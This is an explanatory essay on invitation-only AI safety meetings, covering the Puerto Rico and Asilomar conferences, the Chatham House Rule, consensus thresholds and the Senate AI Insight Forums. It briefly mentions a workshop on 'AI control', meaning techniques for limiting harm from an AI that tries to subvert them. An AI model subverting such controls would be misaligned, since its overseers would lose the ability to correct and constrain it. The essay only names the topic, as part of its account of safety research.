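# Objections to closed, invitation-only meetings in AI safety, and the case for them

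## What a closed AI safety meeting is, and how the practice began

A closed meeting is open only to invited people, and its organisers may also keep the guest list, the discussion or both private. Since 2015, such meetings have produced several influential statements on the risks of artificial intelligence, as well as research agendas and policy positions. Critics object that company heads, wealthy donors and one intellectual circle have used them to speak for everyone, while AI ethics researchers, affected workers and most of the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania) were left out. Defenders answer that rivals, officials and employees speak candidly only in small private groups.

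Much of the dispute is between two communities with similar names. The AI safety community consists of researchers and policy specialists who worry mainly about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Their worst case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The AI ethics community works mainly on harms that people suffer now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. A person can worry about both. In *OK doomer*, GZERO Media quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who appears often in this history, as saying that people who fear catastrophe have to support "those who are warning about immediate harms". His reason was partly tactical, since he wanted allies for safety standards. He also took for granted that there are two groups, and an organiser who invites only one of them will probably get that group's sense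 of what is urgent.

### What "closed" can mean

People who call a meeting closed may mean any of six things. The most basic is whether the organiser invites each guest by name or selects from applicants. The second is whether outsiders can learn who came. The third is whether journalists must stay away or may attend on conditions. The fourth is whether participants may quote each other by name, repeat arguments without attribution, or repeat nothing. The last two concern meetings that end in a consensus statement, a published text that claims to give the participants' shared view. They are who writes the statement, sometimes before the guests arrive, and whether it records that some participants disagreed.

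An organiser can decide separately whom to invite and whether to publish the guest list, the remarks and any statement. If the guest list is public but the remarks are not, outsiders can see who attended but not who argued for what. If a statement is published without the guest list, they can't tell whose conclusions they are reading. Different objections to closed meetings therefore need different remedies. A full transcript would not help someone who objects that no trade unionist was there, and inviting a more varied group would do little to address a complaint about secret influence if the guest list stayed secret.

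### The Chatham House Rule

Many organisers govern how remarks may be shared with the Chatham House Rule, which they borrow from the study of foreign affairs. The Royal Institute of International Affairs, whose London headquarters is Chatham House, formally adopted the Rule in 1927, according to Chatham House's *Our history*. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* explains that the aim was to give speakers anonymity. Under the current wording, the Rule can apply to all or part of a meeting. Participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not disclose the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant.

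The Chatham House Rule protects participants who stay silent as well as those who speak, so a participant who tells a colleague who was there has broken it. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a conference handout that reproduces Chatham House's own questions and answers, says organisers may not publish a list of participants, which should not go beyond the people at the meeting. The Rule allows some flexibility because organisers sometimes have to name speakers to publicise an event, and Chatham House is more concerned with what people pass on afterwards.

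The Rule used to be stricter. Chatham House refined the 1927 text in 1992, and under the wording in Chatham House (2001), participants could not mention that they had heard something at one of the institute's meetings. Chatham House revised the Rule again in 2002, and the current text has no such clause.

Under Chatham House's definitions, "off the record" is stricter than the Chatham House Rule, because nobody may use the information for publication. A journalist at a meeting under the Rule could print an argument she heard there if she gave no clue to who made it, but she could print nothing she heard off the record. Chatham House reserves off-the-record meetings for cases where it thinks the Rule is too weak. Its events are normally on the record, and only a small proportion of its meetings fall under the Rule.

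In 2001 the institute explained that the Rule lets people speak as individuals, voice views their organisations may not share, and worry less about how a public quotation would affect their reputations. Under its present code, the Rule is for meetings where participants might hold back because of a perceived allegiance, such as to an employer, a party, a government or an ideology. Much of the case for private meetings on AI rests on the claim that people speak more freely when their remarks won't be attributed to them. Chatham House can discipline a member who breaks the Rule, but elsewhere the Rule works only if the guests regard it as morally binding. The Rule does not determine who is invited, whether journalists may come, or who writes up the result.

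### Puerto Rico, January 2015

In 2008–09, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a presidential panel where a selected group of researchers discussed the long-term future of AI. The first full example of the closed format in AI safety was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It was the first conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded in 2014.

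The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven. Five worked at companies building AI: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, and the three founders of DeepMind, a laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier. The committee also included both co-chairs of the AAAI panel, Horvitz and Bart Selman. The institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provided funding and organisational support. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations and also gave a talk at the conference.

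About eighty people came. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains 77 biographies, and the caption to the institute's group photograph lists 79 people; combined, the two lists contain 84 names. At least eleven of the 77 worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel and a senior manager on its public policy team. About twenty more belonged to, or had helped to found, one of four organisations concerned with existential risk: the host, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Most of the others were academics in computer science, economics, law and philosophy. There were also a few investors, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and the science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge.

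The last morning was on law and ethics, and the attendees included Wendell Wallach, who had co-written a book on teaching robots right from wrong, and James Moor, a pioneer of computer ethics. The other main sessions covered the economic impact of AI, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself would rapidly outstrip humans. Despite the session on ethics, the programme does not mention discrimination or surveillance, the subjects that later defined the AI ethics community.

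The organisers kept the press out because, they said, they wanted "candid and constructive discussions". According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they did not make the conference public until it was over. The organisers also invoked "Chatham House Rules", which they explained to mean that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". This is stricter than the real Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat anything as long as they hide its source. In San Juan, guests needed the speaker's consent to repeat anything, which is close to off the record. The institute was looser than Chatham House about the guest list, publishing names, biographies and a photograph, all of which the real Rule forbids. Outsiders could therefore see almost everyone who had attended, though the author Sam Harris is in the photograph but not among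 the biographies, which puzzled a reader of the LessWrong post.

Most speakers also posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), and the programme links to slides for thirteen of the seventeen speakers. The four without slides include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk, two of the guests whose views outsiders would most have wanted to read, though they may not have used any. The institute posted no record of the panel discussions or the afternoon breakout sessions, where disagreements probably surfaced.

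Tegmark wanted the conference to produce agreement. In a passage from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he says the goal was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", away from arguments about how worried to be and towards concrete research projects that people could start at once. On its own pages, the institute describes the goal more mildly, as having the guests identify promising research directions. The two accounts are compatible, but Tegmark's makes it clearer that the organisers meant to set aside the argument over how much to worry.

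The result was an open letter with a longer document of research priorities attached. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates the letter to 11 January, six days after the guests left, and counts more than 70 signatories. The institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), gives the same date. (The institute's page for the letter now carries a date in October 2015, which cannot be the original publication date.) According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the first draft of both texts was written by Tegmark, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley computer scientist on the organising committee) and Daniel Dewey (a guest from the Future of Humanity Institute). The drafts reflected "many of the priorities and perspectives" that the attendees had discussed. In a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), one invited participant recalled that the letter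 was "circulated at the conference", which suggests that a text existed before the guests left.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, is mild. Its signatories declare a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They recommend research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", in fields from economics and law to computer security, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention the intelligence explosion, which had taken up a whole session titled "science or fiction?". The drafters may have left it out because the guests could not agree on it, or they may never have meant to include it. A reader cannot tell which, because the letter does not describe any disagreement.

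Still, the letter was much less closed than the meeting. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in machine learning who are on neither guest list, all signed it, and the total has since passed 11,000. But a few people at the conference had chosen its subject and wording, and everyone else could only decide whether to sign. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported that Musk soon gave $10 million for research grants.

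### The format since then

The Future of Life Institute held another conference in Puerto Rico in January 2019. By the mid-2020s, FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit founded in 2022, was regularly organising such events. Its Alignment Workshops bring together researchers from companies, universities and governments to discuss how to make AI systems act as people intend. They have taken place in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego and London.

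FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) sets out the conditions for an event held in London on 2–3 March 2026. Everything at the venue and on the event's online platforms was off the record by default, though plenary speakers could choose to go on the record, and any participant could agree to let a reporter use a conversation. This default was much like the one in San Juan, where nothing said could be shared outside the room without the speaker's permission. But the London event treated the press in the opposite way, letting registered journalists move around freely if they wore badges and did not record or photograph private sessions without everyone's consent.

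The previous workshop, in San Diego on 1–2 December 2025, had more than 300 participants, and FAR.AI put full recordings on YouTube. Its written summary, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), covers a keynote by Bengio and talks by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, some of them unflattering to the industry. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that current models, without monitoring, can already "do a lot of quite scary things". Prepared talks, however, are the part of a meeting where speakers need privacy least. Anyone may express interest in attending future workshops, but FAR.AI presumably still decides who gets in. If so, the San Diego meeting was closed only in that FAR.AI controlled admission.

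FAR.AI also runs or supports smaller meetings on single subjects, which it lists under *Specialized Workshops*. In April 2024 a group of AI scientists met in Berkeley to discuss quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. The meeting led to a joint position paper, much as San Juan had led to the letter. The meetings of 2025 were a security forum in Paris in February, a London conference in March on "AI control" (techniques for limiting the damage from an AI that tries to subvert them), and a policy conference in Washington on 31 May and 1 June. More than 150 people attended the Washington conference, and FAR.AI promised recordings from the on-the-record sessions only. In November 2025 FAR.AI invited journalists and editors to spend a day with AI safety researchers in a Washington hotel. FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* describes the event.

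Four other meetings come up repeatedly in the dispute:

- January 2017, Asilomar, California: the Future of Life Institute's next large conference, which produced 23 principles for AI and whose guests, in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.
- September to December 2023, Washington: the Senate's AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard company heads and other invited guests.
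- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: the British government's AI Safety Summit, for invited governments, companies and experts.
- 2026, New Orleans: a closed meeting that bears on whether different guests or different rules would satisfy the critics.

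## The objection that experts settled a public question among themselves

Even if every guest at a closed meeting were wise and disinterested, some critics would still object to the meeting on democratic grounds. Their argument runs from three premises to a conclusion:

1. Decisions about how to develop and use AI bind everyone, including people who never chose to have anything to do with it.
2. The people whom a decision binds should help set its agenda (which questions are open, and which answers anyone will consider) as well as receive the result.
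3. A private meeting of experts fixes the agenda before anyone else has a say.
4. Therefore such a meeting deprives the public of a say it ought to have had, however good the experts' conclusions are.

Defenders rarely deny that the question concerns everyone, and someone who fears human extinction hardly could. They mostly deny that the meeting settled it. They argue that organisers settle nothing if they publish the talks, let anyone sign the resulting text and bind nobody with it. Some also argue that when a question is technical, the people who understand it should discuss it first. Both sides cite as a precedent the 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, where the Future of Life Institute held its own conference in 2017.

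### Recombinant DNA, 1972–1975

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and colleagues made recombinant DNA, a molecule that combines DNA from different sources, by joining DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the molecule into living *E. coli*, but Berg gave up the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what followed. In 1973 Herbert Boyer presented a technique that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the conference where he spoke voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on some kinds of recombinant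 DNA experiment. Not everyone agreed with the moratorium, but as far as Grace could find, everyone kept to it.

The Asilomar conference met in February 1975 to help decide whether to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, count 140 scientists there, plus a handful of lawyers and journalists. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, puts the number of scientists and physicians at 150 and remembers being one of only four participants from outside science. In an article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he says his job was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped, which is different from speaking for the public.

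The participants graded experiments by risk. They kept the most dangerous off limits, as Capron explains in a passage excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, and allowed others once suitable containment was in place. Containment could be physical, such as better laboratory barriers, or biological, such as a strain of *E. coli* bred to die outside the laboratory. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, voted against the organisers' document, as did Stanley Cohen, who had carried out the first successful cloning experiment with Boyer. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made rules based on the recommendations a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

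Grace gives a mixed but broadly favourable account. The moratorium held, and the scientists relaxed the rules as evidence came in, as they had hoped to. Laboratories became safer in general, which mattered because many newcomers to the field had little experience handling microbes. Berg told her that the scientists won public trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work. But the dangers they feared turned out to be almost non-existent, so the conference can't be credited with averting them, and Grace couldn't tell whether the precautions would have been enough if the dangers had been real. She also reports that the scientists wanted to avoid government regulation and get on with their experiments.

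The 1975 organisers let journalists in, unlike those in San Juan forty years later, but excluded two subjects in advance: the social consequences of genetic engineering, including the engineering of humans, and its military uses. One working group recommended a treaty against military uses anyway. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, complained that participants considered only experiments they were interested in doing and ignored what companies might do with the technique.

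Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science, and Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, are among the best-known critics of this narrowing. Blue and Hogan explain that the phrase "gets democracy wrong" is based on Hurlbut's work. He argues that a society should shape its technologies through a shared idea of the public good rather than leave that to people who stand to profit from them. Once experts have defined the problem as laboratory safety, the public can ask whether the laboratories are safe, but has much less chance to ask whether anyone should alter human genes or who should own the results. In 2018 Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into the governance of gene editing.

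Berg agreed that the discussion had been narrow, but thought it had worked because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. This defence has some merit. A few days among molecular biologists would have been a poor way to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering, and critics would have had more to complain about if the participants had tried. The conference also did not prevent a public body from reopening the question, which helps the defenders. Grace mentions that the local council in Cambridge (the home of Harvard and MIT) imposed its own ban on the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. But this example also helps the critics, because it showed that ordinary citizens could take part in overseeing the research.

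### Second thoughts about the model

In 2000 Capron organised a meeting to mark the 25th anniversary of the 1975 conference. Many of the original organisers came, along with philosophers, historians, ethicists, legal scholars and government officials. By Blue and Hogan's account, the participants agreed that the 1975 model was out of date. Opinions on biotechnology had become so polarised that consensus was difficult or impossible. The dispute over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that scientists could not use promises of safe containment to reassure people who were worried about commerce and ethics. Genomics also now involved a great deal of money, and scientists with a commercial interest were not convincing as their own regulators.

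The participants concluded that future meetings should include people other than scientists and developers. Several later organisers tried this, including Berg, who helped arrange a 2015 workshop on editing heritable human genes that brought in bioethicists and lawyers. Rufo and Ficorilli, critics whom Blue and Hogan cite, argued in 2019 that even these broader meetings mainly secure support for government by experts and for commercialisation. Their argument concerns the second premise, since an ethicist who is invited to discuss a scientist's questions still hasn't chosen those questions.

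In 2008 Berg urged scientists from publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the wider public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate research "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan use this warning against the 2017 conference on AI. It is awkward for anyone who cites 1975 as a precedent, since Google, Facebook and other companies already employed many of the leading AI researchers by 2017. A defender could reply that if company scientists are doing the research, a meeting without them won't change how they do it. That is a good reason to invite them, but a weaker reason to have them help write the principles they will later be judged by.

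### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute's invitation-only conference ran from the evening of 5 January 2017 until lunchtime on 8 January, after a workshop for researchers it funded. All seven members of the scientific organising committee had also served on the committee for San Juan. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recalled in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that he tried to decline because he had no qualifications in AI, but the organisers told him they wanted people from diverse fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

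The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and guests wrote the principles:

1. Before the conference, the organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the different views about how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the people who were coming, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
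3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft. They added some principles, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.

The final list had 23 principles, and the institute states that each had the support of at least 90% of the participants. The widely reported figure is therefore correct if the host counted correctly. The institute's account gives no score for any principle and does not list the proposals that failed. The account has also been revised. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (2017) quotes an effusive passage from the first version that is no longer there, and the current text, though dated January 2017, describes the principles as having "since become" among the most influential of their kind.

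Five of the principles concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues. Under the privacy principle, people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. Under the last principle, developers should create superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization", in the wording on the Future of Life Institute's page. Anyone could then sign the principles. Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300 signatures, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. By 2023 there were 5,720.

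Supporters and critics of the conference reacted similarly to the text. Alexander, who loved the conference, called most of the draft principles "generic platitudes". Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study how societies deal with new technology, thought the principles were "good stuff" but "rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017), they objected mainly to the absence of a wider democratic discussion. Maynard is in the conference's group photograph, so he was in a position to know what had happened.

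The 23 principles are bland and don't show how fiercely some participants argued over them. During a lunch session on the wording, a Harvard professor calmly led Alexander's table to what seemed the right answers, but Alexander's girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

### What a 90% threshold does

The 90% threshold accounts for much of the principles' blandness. In a group of 100, any 11 people can keep a principle out by withholding support, even if the other 89 support it.

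Suppose that the 100 guests split 60 to 40 in favor of governments licensing the most powerful AI systems. The proposal falls 30 votes short of the 90 it needs, and the opposite proposal falls 50 short. The published list therefore leaves licensing out, which suits the 40 much better than the 60 because no licensing exists now. To include anything on the subject, the drafters have to weaken it until 30 of the opponents can accept it. A statement such as "Developers of powerful systems should take great care" would probably pass.

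A defender can say that this is how a consensus statement should work, since a bare majority should not speak for the whole meeting. The rule also gives small groups some protection. Eleven civil liberties lawyers could have struck out a principle they thought dangerous, but they could not have added one without winning over 79 other people. This favors people who are content with existing rules, and only need to block new principles, over people who think those rules are inadequate and need to add some.

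The real meeting was larger. The institute's event page, Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), lists 157 people as in or missing from the group photograph, including one unidentified person. If all of them voted, 16 could block a principle. At least eighteen guests worked for Google, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu or Apple, according to the programme and the Future of Life Institute's biographies. Had they voted together, they could have blocked any principle. There is no evidence that they did, and employees of rival firms may well have disagreed, but an outsider can't rule out a joint vote without seeing which proposals failed.

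The same gap makes it hard to interpret complaints about omissions. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, pointed out that the two principles on transparency covered only the causes of harm and the explanation of judicial decisions. Hibbard, who had been a guest in San Juan, wanted developers to be open about what advanced systems are for and how they work. Perhaps someone at Asilomar proposed this and it fell short of 90% support, or perhaps nobody thought of it. In the first case, a substantial minority of guests didn't want it, which would be worth knowing.

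Signatories can also disagree about a principle that passed. Under the "Capability Caution" principle, nobody should make strong assumptions about how far AI's abilities can grow, because experts do not agree. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed it. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its account, he said that as a scientist he had to agree with the sentence, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He thought this a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare accordingly. The institute deserves some credit for printing both comments, but each man counted as one signature, and readers cannot learn from the total how the two differed.

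### Three charges against the 2017 process

Blue and Hogan, who work at two Canadian universities, make the most developed case against the conference. They charge that the institute used it to promote longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time), that it gave the public little chance to take part, and that it strengthened industry's control over how governments and others would govern AI.

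Blue and Hogan get some facts wrong, including the size of the conference, which they say had "over 1000 participants". Conn's page identifies 157, and IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives 150. They may have confused the guests with the signatories, who already numbered more than 1,500 when CSER reported on the conference at the end of January. If anything, the correction helps their argument, because 157 people are much less representative than a thousand.

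Blue and Hogan's list of missing scholars is also unreliable. They name six people who were "conspicuously absent" from the conference: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Meredith Whittaker. But Whittaker attended. She appears in the photograph caption and the biographies, where the institute describes her as the head of a Google research group who had advised civil society organisations on AI. The other five are not on Conn's list. Blue and Hogan also include the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru did not found until 2021. The works they cite by Noble, Buolamwini, Bender and Gebru all date from 2018 or later, so an organiser in 2016 might not have thought of these four scholars.

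Blue and Hogan go further and claim that nobody at the conference represented the perspective of groups whom AI already harms, which is too strong. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, whose biography lists data discrimination among her subjects, spoke on the panel about law. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch were on the panel about governance. It would be fairer to say that such people were few and came as guests of somebody else. Blue and Hogan also say that the missing scholars did not sign the principles, but anyone could sign, so this is at most evidence that the scholars disagreed.

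The charge about longtermism has better support than its critics might expect, although the conference programme was fairly balanced. Only one of the five half-day sessions was on superintelligence. Another was on creating human-level AI, and the rest covered progress since San Juan, the economy, and law, policy and ethics. Blue and Hogan's description of a conference about "doomsday speculations" doesn't fit this programme. Neither does their claim that much of it was about ways to circumvent regulation, since the question for the session on law was how to update legal systems and treaties. But Alexander explained the balance as a way to attract prestigious researchers. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that the organisers had drawn them in with respectable subjects such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, then put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. He considered this a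 great success, and wrote that the conference had made it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, somewhat regardless of whether everyone did.

Alexander was guessing at the organisers' motives, and a person can worry about superintelligence without being a longtermist. But he admired the conference, and even he described it as doing much of what Blue and Hogan accuse it of, which was to make one question respectable and give the impression that experts had agreed it was important.

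Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists who led the first Asilomar with the wealthy people and institutions behind the second, "all with vested financial interests in AI development". "All" is an exaggeration. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were among the sponsors, and three of the seven committee members worked for Microsoft, Google or IBM, but Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Erik Brynjolfsson and Max Tegmark were on the committee as university professors. Berg's worry about corporate scientists is still reasonable for a committee like this.

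The remaining charge is the democratic argument itself, that the public had little chance to take part. Blue and Hogan concede that the institute made the proceedings and principles public. They object that people outside the conference could not shape its agenda or the discussion, which is true by the institute's own account of the drafting.

### How far the replies go

Defenders first point out that the institute published the talks. The guests were under what the organisers called a "FrieNDA", a joking name for a non-disclosure agreement among friends, so the institute posted recordings only with the speakers' approval. Nearly everyone seems to have approved, and unlike in San Juan, the institute also posted most of the panel discussions. Outsiders can watch Musk, Tallinn and Demis Hassabis discuss superintelligence. But the guests wrote the principles off stage, in small groups, at lunch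 and through surveys, and the institute's account of the process doesn't record who argued for what.

The open signature form is a weaker reply. Someone who came across the principles in February 2017 could sign them or not, much as with the 2015 letter, but could not change the text. The Future of Life Institute did open an online discussion and told readers to "feel free to disagree". In November it had Stilgoe and Maynard on its podcast, in *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies* (2017), to discuss, among other things, how the public could have a say. An institute that wanted to shut critics out would not have done this. But the public debate began after the text was final. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended for CSER, looked forward to "more partners from around the world" joining the conversation, but under the second premise, joining the conversation is not enough.

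The principles were also not binding, so the 2017 conference was much less powerful than the one in 1975, after which a scientist who ignored the containment rules could lose her funding. But the democratic argument is about agendas, which a text with no legal force can still shape. Blue and Hogan cite a study that found the principles had influenced later frameworks, and the institute used them as an authority in its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution of the California Legislature that creates no legal duties, expresses support for the 23 principles "as guiding values". It describes the 3,923 signatories who were not AI or robotics researchers as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", although the institute had called them "others" and anyone could sign online.

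A better answer to the third premise is that the organisers did not invent the agenda. They began with published reports, and one signatory told the Future of Life Institute that he saw the result as "something like a meta-analysis" of principles that Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House had already published. If so, the conference came fairly late in a public discussion. This weakens the claim that 157 people fixed the agenda, although most of the public had no more say in what Stanford or the IEEE wrote than in what happened at Asilomar.

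Defenders who qualify the second premise have a harder time defending the 2017 meeting than the 1975 one. Gizmodo reported that the 2017 organisers hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" but also to ground the work in expert knowledge of AI. Expert knowledge was a sensible basis for the 1975 rules on laboratory containment. But Grace notes that an Asilomar-like process for stem-cell research apparently failed because the controversial questions were not scientific. Many of the 2017 principles address such questions, including who should share in the prosperity that AI creates, how much privacy people should have, and which human values a machine should respect. Machine learning researchers have no special authority on these questions, even though they may know better than anyone whether a system will do what its designers want.

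## The objection that company heads and billionaires had privileged access

Many guests at closed meetings on AI had a great deal to gain, because they ran or had invested in the companies that any new rules would bind. The democratic argument would apply even without this conflict of interest, but critics also fear that such meetings lead to regulatory capture, in which the firms being regulated shape the rules to their own advantage.

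A firm can do this by persuading officials to drop a rule, or by asking for a rule so expensive that smaller competitors can't afford to comply. So a company head who calls for regulation may be sincere or may be trying to shut out rivals, and no one can tell which from the call alone.

Private access could help a firm in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

- A donor who pays for a meeting may influence the guest list or the programme. Letters or drafts in which the organisers changed something at the donor's request would show this.
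- A company that helps choose the topic can keep awkward subjects off it. A critic would look for subjects that outsiders had raised, that the company wanted to avoid, and that the organisers then left out.
- If a company supplies the only technical information, officials may believe things that independent specialists would dispute. The sign would be officials repeating a company's claim when no such specialist had been in the room.
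- A company head may make claims in private that nobody can contest in public. A leaked record that differed from his public statements would be good evidence.

All of this would show influence. Capture is much harder to show, because a critic also has to establish that the rules ended up closer to what the firm wanted than they otherwise would have.

### The donors behind the early conferences

Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the San Juan conference, and he and Elon Musk both sponsored the one at Asilomar. Tallinn was well placed to influence the San Juan programme, but as a founder paying for his own organisations' conference, not an outsider paying for access. Musk's $10 million for research grants came after San Juan, so it can't have paid for that meeting. It may have had some effect on the Asilomar conference, which followed a workshop for researchers whom the institute funded. There is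 no evidence that either man had a session added or removed. Their main influence was probably over which conferences could happen, since someone who wanted to bring eighty people together for a weekend on surveillance would have had to find another donor.

Musk's interests also changed. By September 2023, when he advised the US Senate on AI, he had announced his own AI company, xAI.

### Nine private forums in the Senate

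The Senate's private meetings on AI did not depend on a donor. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" to prepare for legislation. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer thought that traditional committee hearings would not be enough, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). After the first forum he told reporters that later ones could be open to the public (Axios, 2023), but all nine were private.

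The 22 guests at the first meeting, on 13 September 2023, included Musk, Bill Gates, and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the guests' combined net worth at $550 billion. She told Jalonick and O'Brien (*Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, 2023) that it was hard to imagine such a group representing the broader public.

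Each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. More than 60 senators came, but they could not ask questions, as Schumer had planned. In July he had said that he wanted the guests to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat. Raw Story pointed out that the guests could not commit perjury because they were not under oath.

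VentureBeat published the guest list for the first forum, and Miller's tracker has the lists for the other eight. The table sorts the guests by affiliation and counts investors, most consultancies and trade associations as industry.

| Forum (2023) | Places | Industry | Unions | Academics | Civil society, think tanks, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening forum, 13 September | 22 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
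| Innovation, 24 October | 21 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Workforce, 1 November | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| High-impact AI, 1 November | 16 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Elections, 8 November | 18 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Privacy and liability, 8 November | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 19 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Doomsday scenarios, 6 December | 17 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| National security, 6 December | 21 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
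| Total | 165 | 72 | 16 | 22 | 55 |

A few people could go in more than one column, such as Zachary Lipton, who worked for a medical AI company and taught at Carnegie Mellon. Miller's running tallies are close to these figures. After six forums she counted 108 attendees, including 44 from industry, 14 from academia and nearly 40 from civil society, which she defined to include unions and think tanks. After seven forums she counted 127 attendees, 13 of them from unions.

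Industry therefore had about 44% of the places, a large share but not a majority. The average understates industry's access, though, because the first forum was both the most lopsided and the best attended. Apart from the hosts, no more than eleven senators came on any of the later days for which Miller lists them, and only two came to the forum on doomsday scenarios. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who was a guest at the fourth forum, was glad that the later ones were more diverse but unhappy about the first, which she thought was perhaps the most visible.

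Being invited did not guarantee much time to speak, either. The fourth forum had two hours for sixteen guests. Several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of that time. Dominique Harrison wanted to say more about how banks' algorithms treat communities of colour, but did not get another turn.

Miller considered the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Of its 21 attendees, two came from civil society groups (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one from a union. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was attending for the second time, as were Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association. Schumer opened by talking about competition with China and put his first few questions to Schmidt. Most of the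 industry guests, including Schmidt, wanted the government to spend more on AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, replied that there had to be "strict oversight" of such spending. But according to Miller, the guests said little about whether the government should increase its military use of AI at all, or about the dangers of doing so. Of all the forums, this one comes closest to showing how the choice of guests and topic can favour an industry.

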